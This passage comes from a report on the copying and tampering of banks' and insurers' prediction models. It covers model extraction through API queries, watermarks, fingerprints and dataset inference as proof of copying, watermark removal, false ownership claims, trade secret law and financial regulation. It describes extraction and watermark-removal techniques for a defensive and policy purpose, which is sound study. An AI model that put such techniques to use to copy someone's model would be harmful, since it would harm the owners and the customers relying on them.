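The competitors sent many combinations of customer details and recorded the answers, much as someone extracting a model would. But they copied a store of quotes and did not train a substitute model that could price new combinations.

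There seems to be no publicly documented case of someone copying a bank's or insurer's trained model through its API, although sealed court files could contain one. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* states that attackers have rebuilt financial prediction and risk models this way, but names no victim. It also links a large voice fraud to extracted models without describing any extraction. Imitating someone's voice requires recordings of that person, and a copy of a bank's model would not help.

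Blogs also report large fraud losses that they blame on extracted bank models, but they cite no source. These figures deserve no weight unless the writer names the firm or at least explains how investigators knew that the criminals had a copy of the model.

### Why silence is weak evidence

Insider theft leaves evidence that a model owner can find, such as a record of a large download and the suspect's move to a competitor. Someone extracting a model leaves only a log of paid queries, which the owner may delete after 90 days. Court records would therefore show more insider theft than extraction, even if extraction were fairly common.

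If outsiders copied 20 financial models a year, owners noticed one copy in ten, and one in ten of those owners went to court, there would be one public case every five years on average. These numbers are invented, but with ordinary rates of detection and litigation, theft could be a real problem and still lead to few public cases.

Reporting rules add little to the public record of model theft. Data breach laws cover personal data, and a copied scorecard may contain none. American banks must tell their regulator within 36 hours about a computer incident that seriously disrupts their operations, but copying a model through an API doesn't disrupt them. The EU's rules for financial firms take account of lost confidential data, so the theft of a weights file might qualify as a reportable incident. But the firm has to notice the theft first, and the reports mostly stay with supervisors.

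Owners who do notice a theft have reasons to settle privately. A trial can expose the secret it is meant to protect, and in the Headlands case prosecutors asked the judge to close the courtroom for part of the evidence. The distillation campaigns against AI companies became public because those companies were looking for them and wanted governments to act. A small lender has no detection team and little to gain from announcing that its model leaked.

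None of this shows that extraction is common. A fraud ring may find it easier to trick a customer over the phone than to extract a model, and a competitor can often hire the person who built the model.

### Testing a suspect model with a watermark

A watermark is a secret behaviour that an owner trains into a model so that they can recognise copies. The owner chooses unusual inputs, called triggers, and trains the model to answer each in a way it otherwise would not. If a suspect model gives many of the same odd answers, it probably learned them from the original.

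A few matches could be luck. If there are n triggers, and an independent model matches each one with probability p, the chance of at least m matches is:

P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = m to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i triggers out of n. Suppose a lender tries 20 triggers on models built by people who never had access to its own, and these models match 10% of the time. If a rival's model matches eight, the formula with n = 20, p = 0.1 and m = 8 gives about 0.0004, or 1 in 2,400.

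The strength of this evidence depends heavily on p. If models built for this market match 30% of the time, the chance of eight or more matches is 23%, and the lender has no case. The formula also assumes that the triggers are unrelated. If all 20 are applicants with very high incomes and no credit history, an honest rival's model could match every one because of a single quirk.

The 0.0004 is the probability that an honest rival would produce a result at least this strong, not the probability that this rival is innocent. A lender that tests 100 honest rivals to the same standard has about a 4% chance of wrongly accusing at least one. An accusation is much more likely to be correct if the lender already had a reason to suspect the rival, such as a strange pattern of queries.

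The triggers must also survive copying. An attacker who trains a substitute on ordinary applications may never send anything like a trigger, and then the copy won't learn the odd answers. In *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) dealt with this by training a neural network to use the same internal features for triggers as for ordinary inputs. They could identify a copy with 95% confidence in fewer than 100 queries, and the original lost less than 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average.

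The lender could not build anything similar into the example scorecard, because it has only three numbers and changing any of them to mark one applicant would alter the scores of many others. The lender could add a separate rule for the triggers, but an attacker who solves for the three numbers would copy the scorecard without the rule.

### Fingerprints and dataset inference

A fingerprint uses behaviour that the model already has, so the owner doesn't need to change any answers. *IPGuard* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2021) takes inputs close to the decision boundary, because independently trained models tend to put their boundaries in slightly different places. The example lender switches from approval to refusal at a debt ratio of 0.667 with no missed payments and 0.400 with one. If a rival's model switches at both points, and at ten others like them, the owner has good reason to suspect copying.

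Shared mistakes can also serve as a fingerprint if other lenders' models don't make them. Every lender will have approved some borrowers who looked safe and then lost their jobs, so two models agreeing on such a borrower isn't evidence of copying. An approximate copy may not repeat many of the distinctive mistakes, as Oliynyk and colleagues found with images.

An owner can use dataset inference to look for traces of their training data in a suspect model. A model's predictions are usually more certain for records it was trained on than for similar new records, and a copy can inherit some of this difference. The owner measures how far each record lies from the suspect model's decision boundary, then tests whether the average distance is greater for training records than for records held back from training. In *Dataset Inference*, Maini, Yaghini and Papernot (2021) reported identifying copied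 image models with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training records.

Credit data poses a problem for this test. Two lenders may have lent to many of the same people and bought the same bureau records about them, so an honest rival's model could show the same traces. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that the test can wrongly identify a model as stolen even when it was trained on separate data from the same distribution. Sending real borrowers' records to a competitor's API would also raise privacy objections.

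All three tests require access to the suspect model. Access is easy if a rival insurer offers public quotes, but an owner probably can't test a competitor's internal pricing model until a court orders disclosure. If a fraud ring has copied a bank's model, the bank may never find the machine that holds the copy.

### Removal and false accusation

Thieves can try to remove a watermark by training the copy further on clean data, deleting parts of the network or distilling it into a new one. Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested many published schemes against such attacks in *How Robust is Image Classification Deep Neural Network Watermarking?* and concluded that none was robust in practice. Removal takes effort and can reduce the copy's accuracy, so an owner may still catch a careless thief with a watermark, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the suspect model wasn't copied.

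Owners can also make false claims of theft. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that an accuser can search for inputs that many independent models get wrong in the same way, then present them as secret triggers. The method produced false evidence against models that were not stolen, including Amazon's commercial image recognition service.

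An honest owner can guard against this suspicion by fixing the triggers before any dispute. When the lender releases the model, it could deposit the list of triggers with a neutral party or publish a dated hash of the list. Either step proves that the lender did not choose the triggers to fit the suspect. An independent expert should also try the triggers on several unrelated models to measure p, because neither step proves that the triggers are rare.

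### Can a credit model answer wrongly on purpose?

No law seems to ban watermarks in credit models outright, but a watermark that changes a real applicant's decision would be very hard to defend. If it causes a refusal, the lender has to give specific, accurate reasons, and matching an anti-theft test has nothing to do with creditworthiness. If it causes an approval, the lender has made a loan it would otherwise have refused as too risky. The watermark would also work as a backdoor, because anyone who learned the trigger could use it to borrow.

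*DAWN* (Szyller, Atli et al., 2021) proposes that the API change its answers to a small share of each client's queries, below 0.5%, and record which ones. A copy trained on the API's answers also learns the changed ones, which act as a watermark whatever queries the attacker chose. At a lender with 50,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.5% would mean 250 wrong answers to real applicants.

Triggers that no real person could match, such as an application from a 19-year-old with 30 years of repayment history, avoid the harm. But a well-built API should reject that application as invalid, and an exception for triggers would weaken the input checks. The suspect's API may also reject it.

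The lender could instead mark the probability without changing the decision, for example by returning 0.4257 rather than 0.4256 to one broker. A copier could remove such a small mark by rounding. Fingerprints are the better choice for credit models because every applicant still gets the answer the lender intended.

### Trade secret law and contracts

Even conclusive proof of copying doesn't establish that the copying was illegal. Firms rely mostly on trade secret law here, partly because other intellectual property law gives AI little protection, a gap lawyers describe in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*.

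| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Main civil law | Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, alongside state laws | Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, through each country's own law |
| What the owner must show | The information is secret and valuable for that reason, and the owner took reasonable measures to protect it | Almost the same |
| Reverse engineering | Not an improper means in itself | Lawful for a product that is public or lawfully held, unless a valid duty forbids it |
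| Criminal penalties | Up to ten years in prison for an individual | Left to each country |

Reasonable measures to protect a trade secret need not be perfect. Compulife's database was a trade secret even though the public could look up individual quotes. A lender that gives brokers exact probabilities without confidentiality terms or query limits would have a weaker claim.

Reverse engineering means working out how something operates by studying it, and model extraction fits that description. A broker with a valid key can therefore argue that it only studied the answers it paid for, but a thief who uses a stolen key has obtained access unlawfully.

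The Compulife rulings give owners only limited help. The competitors lost because they used a machine to take so much of the database that they threatened Compulife's business, whereas someone can copy the example scorecard with three queries typed by hand. A court that accepts a few manual lookups may find nothing improper in those queries.

A lender's contract can forbid brokers to use its model's answers to build another model. Such a term can make reverse engineering unlawful under the EU trade secrets directive, which allows it only for someone with no valid duty to refrain. In the United States, the lender can sue for breach of contract even if its trade secret claim fails.

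European software law voids contract terms that stop a lawful user of a program from observing how the program works. A broker might invoke this rule, but it never holds a copy of the lender's software, and whether the rule applies seems unsettled.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. If the broker sells its copy to a competitor, the lender has to rely on trade secret law. Both systems allow claims against a buyer who knew or should have known that the secret was stolen. Proving what the buyer knew may be harder than proving that the models match.

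A defendant can also dispute the secret's value. Ho's lawyer told the court that trading code goes stale like an open can of Coke. A fraud model may last only a few months. A lender therefore needs to keep dated copies of each model version and the query logs from when it was live. If the lender has overwritten the version that the broker copied, it will compare the suspect model with the wrong version.

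## What supervisors require and what firms report doing

A lender that keeps query logs and old model versions to prove that someone copied its model may also need some of these records to satisfy its supervisor. Few financial rules mention model theft. Most apply to models only as software, as valuable information or as a source of wrong forecasts, so they address break-ins and unauthorised changes better than they address a customer who copies a model by querying it.

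### The EU and the UK

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to protect the secrecy and integrity of data "whether at rest, in use or in transit", which covers a weights file in storage and on a running server. Firms must also ensure that changes to their systems are "recorded, tested, assessed, approved, implemented and verified in a controlled manner". An employee with valid access to the file would still break this rule by cutting the scorecard's weight on missed payments without approval.

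Firms must keep a register of "all contractual arrangements on the use of ICT services" (ICT is information and communication technology). The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU financial system as a whole. In *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), it says that some firms are exempt from keeping a register, and that the registers may not fully capture open-source components and suppliers further down the chain. A bank that builds its customer chat on a free model from Hugging Face buys no service, so the model might not appear in its register.

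DORA also requires yearly tests of systems that support critical or important functions. Supervisors select some firms, mostly large ones, that must undergo a simulated attack on their live systems at least every three years. Neither requirement specifically mentions model extraction, so a tester could find every weak password at a lender without checking how many queries it takes to copy its credit scorecard.

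A firm has to notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. This rule could apply to the theft of a weights file, but it would seldom apply to someone copying a model through an API, because the firm would rarely notice it.

The EU authorities can also inspect technology suppliers that they designate as critical. Their first list, in November 2025, had 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but none whose main business was developing AI models. A bank that rented a model directly from such a developer therefore gained little from this part of DORA.

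Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". The supplier must then test its resilience and report serious incidents to the regulators. The Treasury had not designated any suppliers when AWS failed in October 2025. The regime mainly addresses disruption, and the theft of one lender's scorecard would not threaten the financial system. Banks also remain responsible for their own security, even if their supplier is designated.

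### New York's monitoring duty

New York's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, applies to banks, insurers and lenders licensed by the state's Department of Financial Services. It protects "nonpublic information", which includes business information whose disclosure or alteration would seriously harm the firm. A valuable credit model fits that description, but a firm could argue that a minor one does not.

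Firms must monitor authorised users and detect "unauthorized access or use of, or tampering with, nonpublic information". Of the financial rules, this one probably comes closest to covering extraction, because someone copying a model through an API is often an authorised user. Whether a broker's queries count as unauthorised may depend on whether its contract forbids using the answers to build another model.

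The regulation also requires firms to run penetration tests every year and to keep certain audit trails, including those for detecting attacks, for three years. A lender that uses its query log to detect attacks therefore cannot delete it after 90 days. Keeping the log longer would help the lender prove that someone copied its model, but it would also give an intruder more data to steal.

### Singapore's guidelines

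Singapore has gone further than most countries in writing guidance specifically about AI. On 7 October 2026 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines that apply to all financial institutions and cover all AI technologies, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). MAS guidelines are not law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing the firm's risks.

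Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes consultation paper on proposed guidelines on AI risk management* summarises the version of the guidelines that MAS proposed in November 2025. Firms would keep an accurate, up-to-date inventory of their AI and ensure that AI systems were "secure, well governed and supported by appropriate controls". They would also review models independently before release, control later changes and document development well enough to reproduce it. The change controls and documentation would make it easier to find an altered model. The summary does not mention model extraction.

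The guidelines will take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the requirements on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on controls over a model's life cycle start on 7 October 2028. The proposal placed security and change control in the second group. If MAS kept that arrangement, the parts most relevant to theft and tampering will start two years after publication.

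MAS also plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for AI agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

### What replaced SR 11-7

For 15 years, American banks managed their models under guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. They also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

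The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, so it covers a bank's credit model but not a customer chatbot that uses generative AI. It is also voluntary in the sense that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe.

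The guidance does not mention theft, tampering or cybersecurity, but some of the practices it recommends would help against tampering. A bank that compares a model's forecasts with what later happened may notice that someone has altered the model. For loans, that could take months, because borrowers need time to default. The guidance describes an effective inventory as one with "sufficient information to understand model risks", which could include where the weights are and who can change them, though a bank would have to decide for itself to record those details.

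Under the guidance, a model's inherent risk rises with its complexity. That makes sense for mistakes, which are harder to find in a complicated model, but the risk of copying often falls as complexity rises. The example scorecard is far easier to copy than a deep neural network. The guidance also considers how much a bank relies on a model, so an important scorecard should still get attention. However, a bank that used the same ranking for security could underprotect its simplest models.

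This bank guidance does not cover many firms with valuable models. Two Sigma, for example, is an investment manager, so the SEC relied on the general duties that advisers owe their clients.

### Rules that name the attacks

The EU's AI Act covers attacks on models in more detail than any of the financial rules above. It classes systems that score people's creditworthiness or price their life and health insurance as high-risk, but excludes fraud detection from the credit category. Providers of high-risk systems must take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to fool a model. The Act also lists "confidentiality attacks", a term broad enough to include extraction. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

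The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect them against cyberattacks, and its preamble mentions "model theft". This duty applies to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, not to the banks that pay to use their models.

| Rule | Stolen weights file | Altered model | Copying through permitted queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | By implication | By implication | Unclear |
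| UK critical third parties regime | By implication, at designated suppliers | By implication, at designated suppliers | No |
| New York regulation | By implication | By implication | Arguable, especially if the contract forbids it |
| Singapore guidelines, as proposed | By implication | By implication | Unclear |
| US model risk guidance | No | Indirectly, through monitoring | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | By implication | Names poisoning | By implication, as a confidentiality attack |

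Most documents that name model extraction are non-binding. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its 2025 catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and the US Treasury defined it in its 2024 report. In February 2026, the Treasury also released a voluntary framework for AI in finance, with 230 control objectives.

### What worried supervisors in 2026

Financial supervisors spent much of 2026 responding to AI that helps attackers find and exploit software flaws. Crisanto and colleagues found that authorities in 11 jurisdictions were strengthening existing rules on cybersecurity and resilience instead of writing AI-specific cyber regimes. They mainly want faster repairs, better recovery plans and more involvement from boards. In Britain, a joint group of authorities and firms expects the time allowed for repairs to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases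 hours.

For AI agents, Crisanto and colleagues add activity logs, limits on the data and tools an agent can reach, human approval for important actions and a reliable way to stop the agent. The logs and limits would also help against someone using an agent to steal a model or its training data.

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority has added the risk that a foreign government will cut off access to a model, as the US government did in June 2026.

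The International Monetary Fund is more concerned about the scale of attacks than about new kinds of attack. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, warn that attacks can spread quickly through shared technology and suppliers, and recommend controls that limit the damage from a single breach. They also argue that firms have too little incentive of their own to manage cyber risk adequately. The same could be true of firms that supply models. If a company sells one fraud-detection model to 50 banks and a fraud ring copies it, the company may lose a few contracts, while all 50 banks face payments that the ring has tested on its copy.

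The ESRB is more pessimistic, concluding that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" for the increase in cyber risk. It also identifies a conflict within the rules, because requiring firms to test and approve changes before making them slows urgent repairs. Skipping those steps can cause an outage, and the ESRB points to the CrowdStrike incident of July 2024, which cost Fortune 500 companies an estimated $5 billion or more.

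Those same approval steps are a main defence against tampering. A bank could let staff install security patches quickly but still require a second person to approve any change to a model's parameters, since few credit models need such changes within an hour. This is harder with fraud models, because a bank may want to update them the same day a new scam appears.

Supervisors seem to have similar priorities when they question banks privately. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources, describes questions from three American regulators, including the Federal Reserve. The regulators ask whether banks use Chinese-developed technology, whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems. The Bank of England and the European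 Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their recovery plans.

None of the reported questions is about whether outsiders can copy a bank's own models. The supervisors' priorities are reasonable, because the South Korean attacks caused losses of data and money and there is no publicly documented case of a bank model being copied through its API. Better defences against break-ins will also protect weights files. But a bank could do everything these supervisors want and still give any broker enough information to copy its scorecard.

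### What firms say they do

There is little evidence on what firms do in practice, and most of it concerns AI governance in general. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 British financial firms, 84% said they had someone accountable for their approach to AI. Only 34% said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% said they partly understood it, often because another company had built the model. A firm that only partly understands a supplier's model will struggle to tell whether someone has altered it. Because the firms reported on themselves, their answers may overstate their accountability and understanding.

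**Model inventories** seem to be widespread among large banks. The Federal Reserve calls them common industry practice. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for about 150 banks, asset managers and other financial companies in Asia, says many parent companies keep a single inventory for the whole group. But it says recording every use of AI in full would be an "immense operational burden", which suggests that many inventories are incomplete.

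There is even less evidence on **adversarial testing**, in which a firm attacks its own model to find weaknesses. *Adversarial Machine Learning-Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with people who built or secured machine learning systems at 28 organisations. Interviewees at 25 of them said they lacked the right tools to protect these systems. Only a few of the organisations were banks, and the interviews are too old to show what banks do now.

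No public survey of financial firms seems to report how many log API queries in enough detail to detect copying, or how many check suppliers specifically for extraction. Supervisors could find out by adding two questions to the surveys they already run.

Repair figures are a useful check on what firms say about themselves. Crisanto and colleagues cite a Verizon study in which organisations across all industries fully repaired only 26% of the critical flaws on a US government list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. Inspections also tend to produce less favourable results than questionnaires. For example, the South Korean authorities' review found deficiencies at nearly a quarter of firms.

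### Does finance need rules specific to AI?

ASIFMA, an industry group, responded to the Singapore proposal in January 2026. It supported risk-based guidelines but wanted firms to use the technology and outsourcing rules they already follow. It objected to a mandatory new AI committee, since most firms already have committees that oversee several kinds of risk. It also warned that detailed rules could soon become obsolete, and that the proposal still seemed designed for traditional machine learning although firms were adopting language models and agents.

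The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued AI-specific guidelines, which firms can apply in proportion to their risks. The argument for specific guidelines is that general technology rules leave each firm to work out how to apply them to a model. A security team may protect the server and a modelling team may check the forecasts, without either team considering what an outsider can learn from the model's outputs.

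The research on extraction supports ASIFMA on one point. ASIFMA argued that firms should judge risk by how they use AI and what harm could follow, and that complexity is an unreliable guide.

ASIFMA's argument about suppliers is weaker. It wanted the guidelines to focus on AI that a firm buys directly and leave out AI that a supplier uses to provide some other service. MAS seems to have rejected this. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will be accountable for AI in the services they deliver, including AI that third parties operate. If someone tampers with a credit bureau's scoring model, a lender that relies on the scores makes bad loans whether or not it bought the model. ASIFMA is right, though, that a small lender cannot inspect every supplier. Such a lender has little power to make a large credit bureau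 open its systems.

The dispute over inventories looks easier to settle. ASIFMA would accept a short entry for low-risk uses and a full one for important ones. For security, the short entry could cover who owns the model, where its weights are, who can query it and what it returns. That would be enough to find a forgotten test API that still returns exact probabilities. ASIFMA also asked whether several agents running on one system need separate entries. Agents with different permissions should have separate entries, because an intruder who takes over an agent gets its permissions.

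According to KPMG's *Model risk management* (2026), American regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their new guidance because it is "novel and rapidly evolving", and planned to ask the industry for information about AI models. Waiting avoids rules that might be out of date within a year, but for now each bank has to decide for itself how to control the language models it already uses.

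The case for a separate AI regime is weak for break-ins and tampering. Regulators penalised Capital One and Two Sigma under general duties, and both firms had failed to follow what was already standard practice. The case is stronger for model extraction through permitted queries, because a firm can follow most of the current rules carefully without considering it.

Supervisors could address that gap with a few lines of guidance. Firms that test the security of a prediction API outsiders can reach would also have the tester try to copy the model, using as many queries and identities as a real attacker could plausibly obtain. The test would take an afternoon for a scorecard but could take weeks for a boosted fraud model, which would be expensive for a small lender that rents the model. The vendor could pay for one test and share the results with all its clients, although a detailed report on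 how to copy the model would need careful protection.
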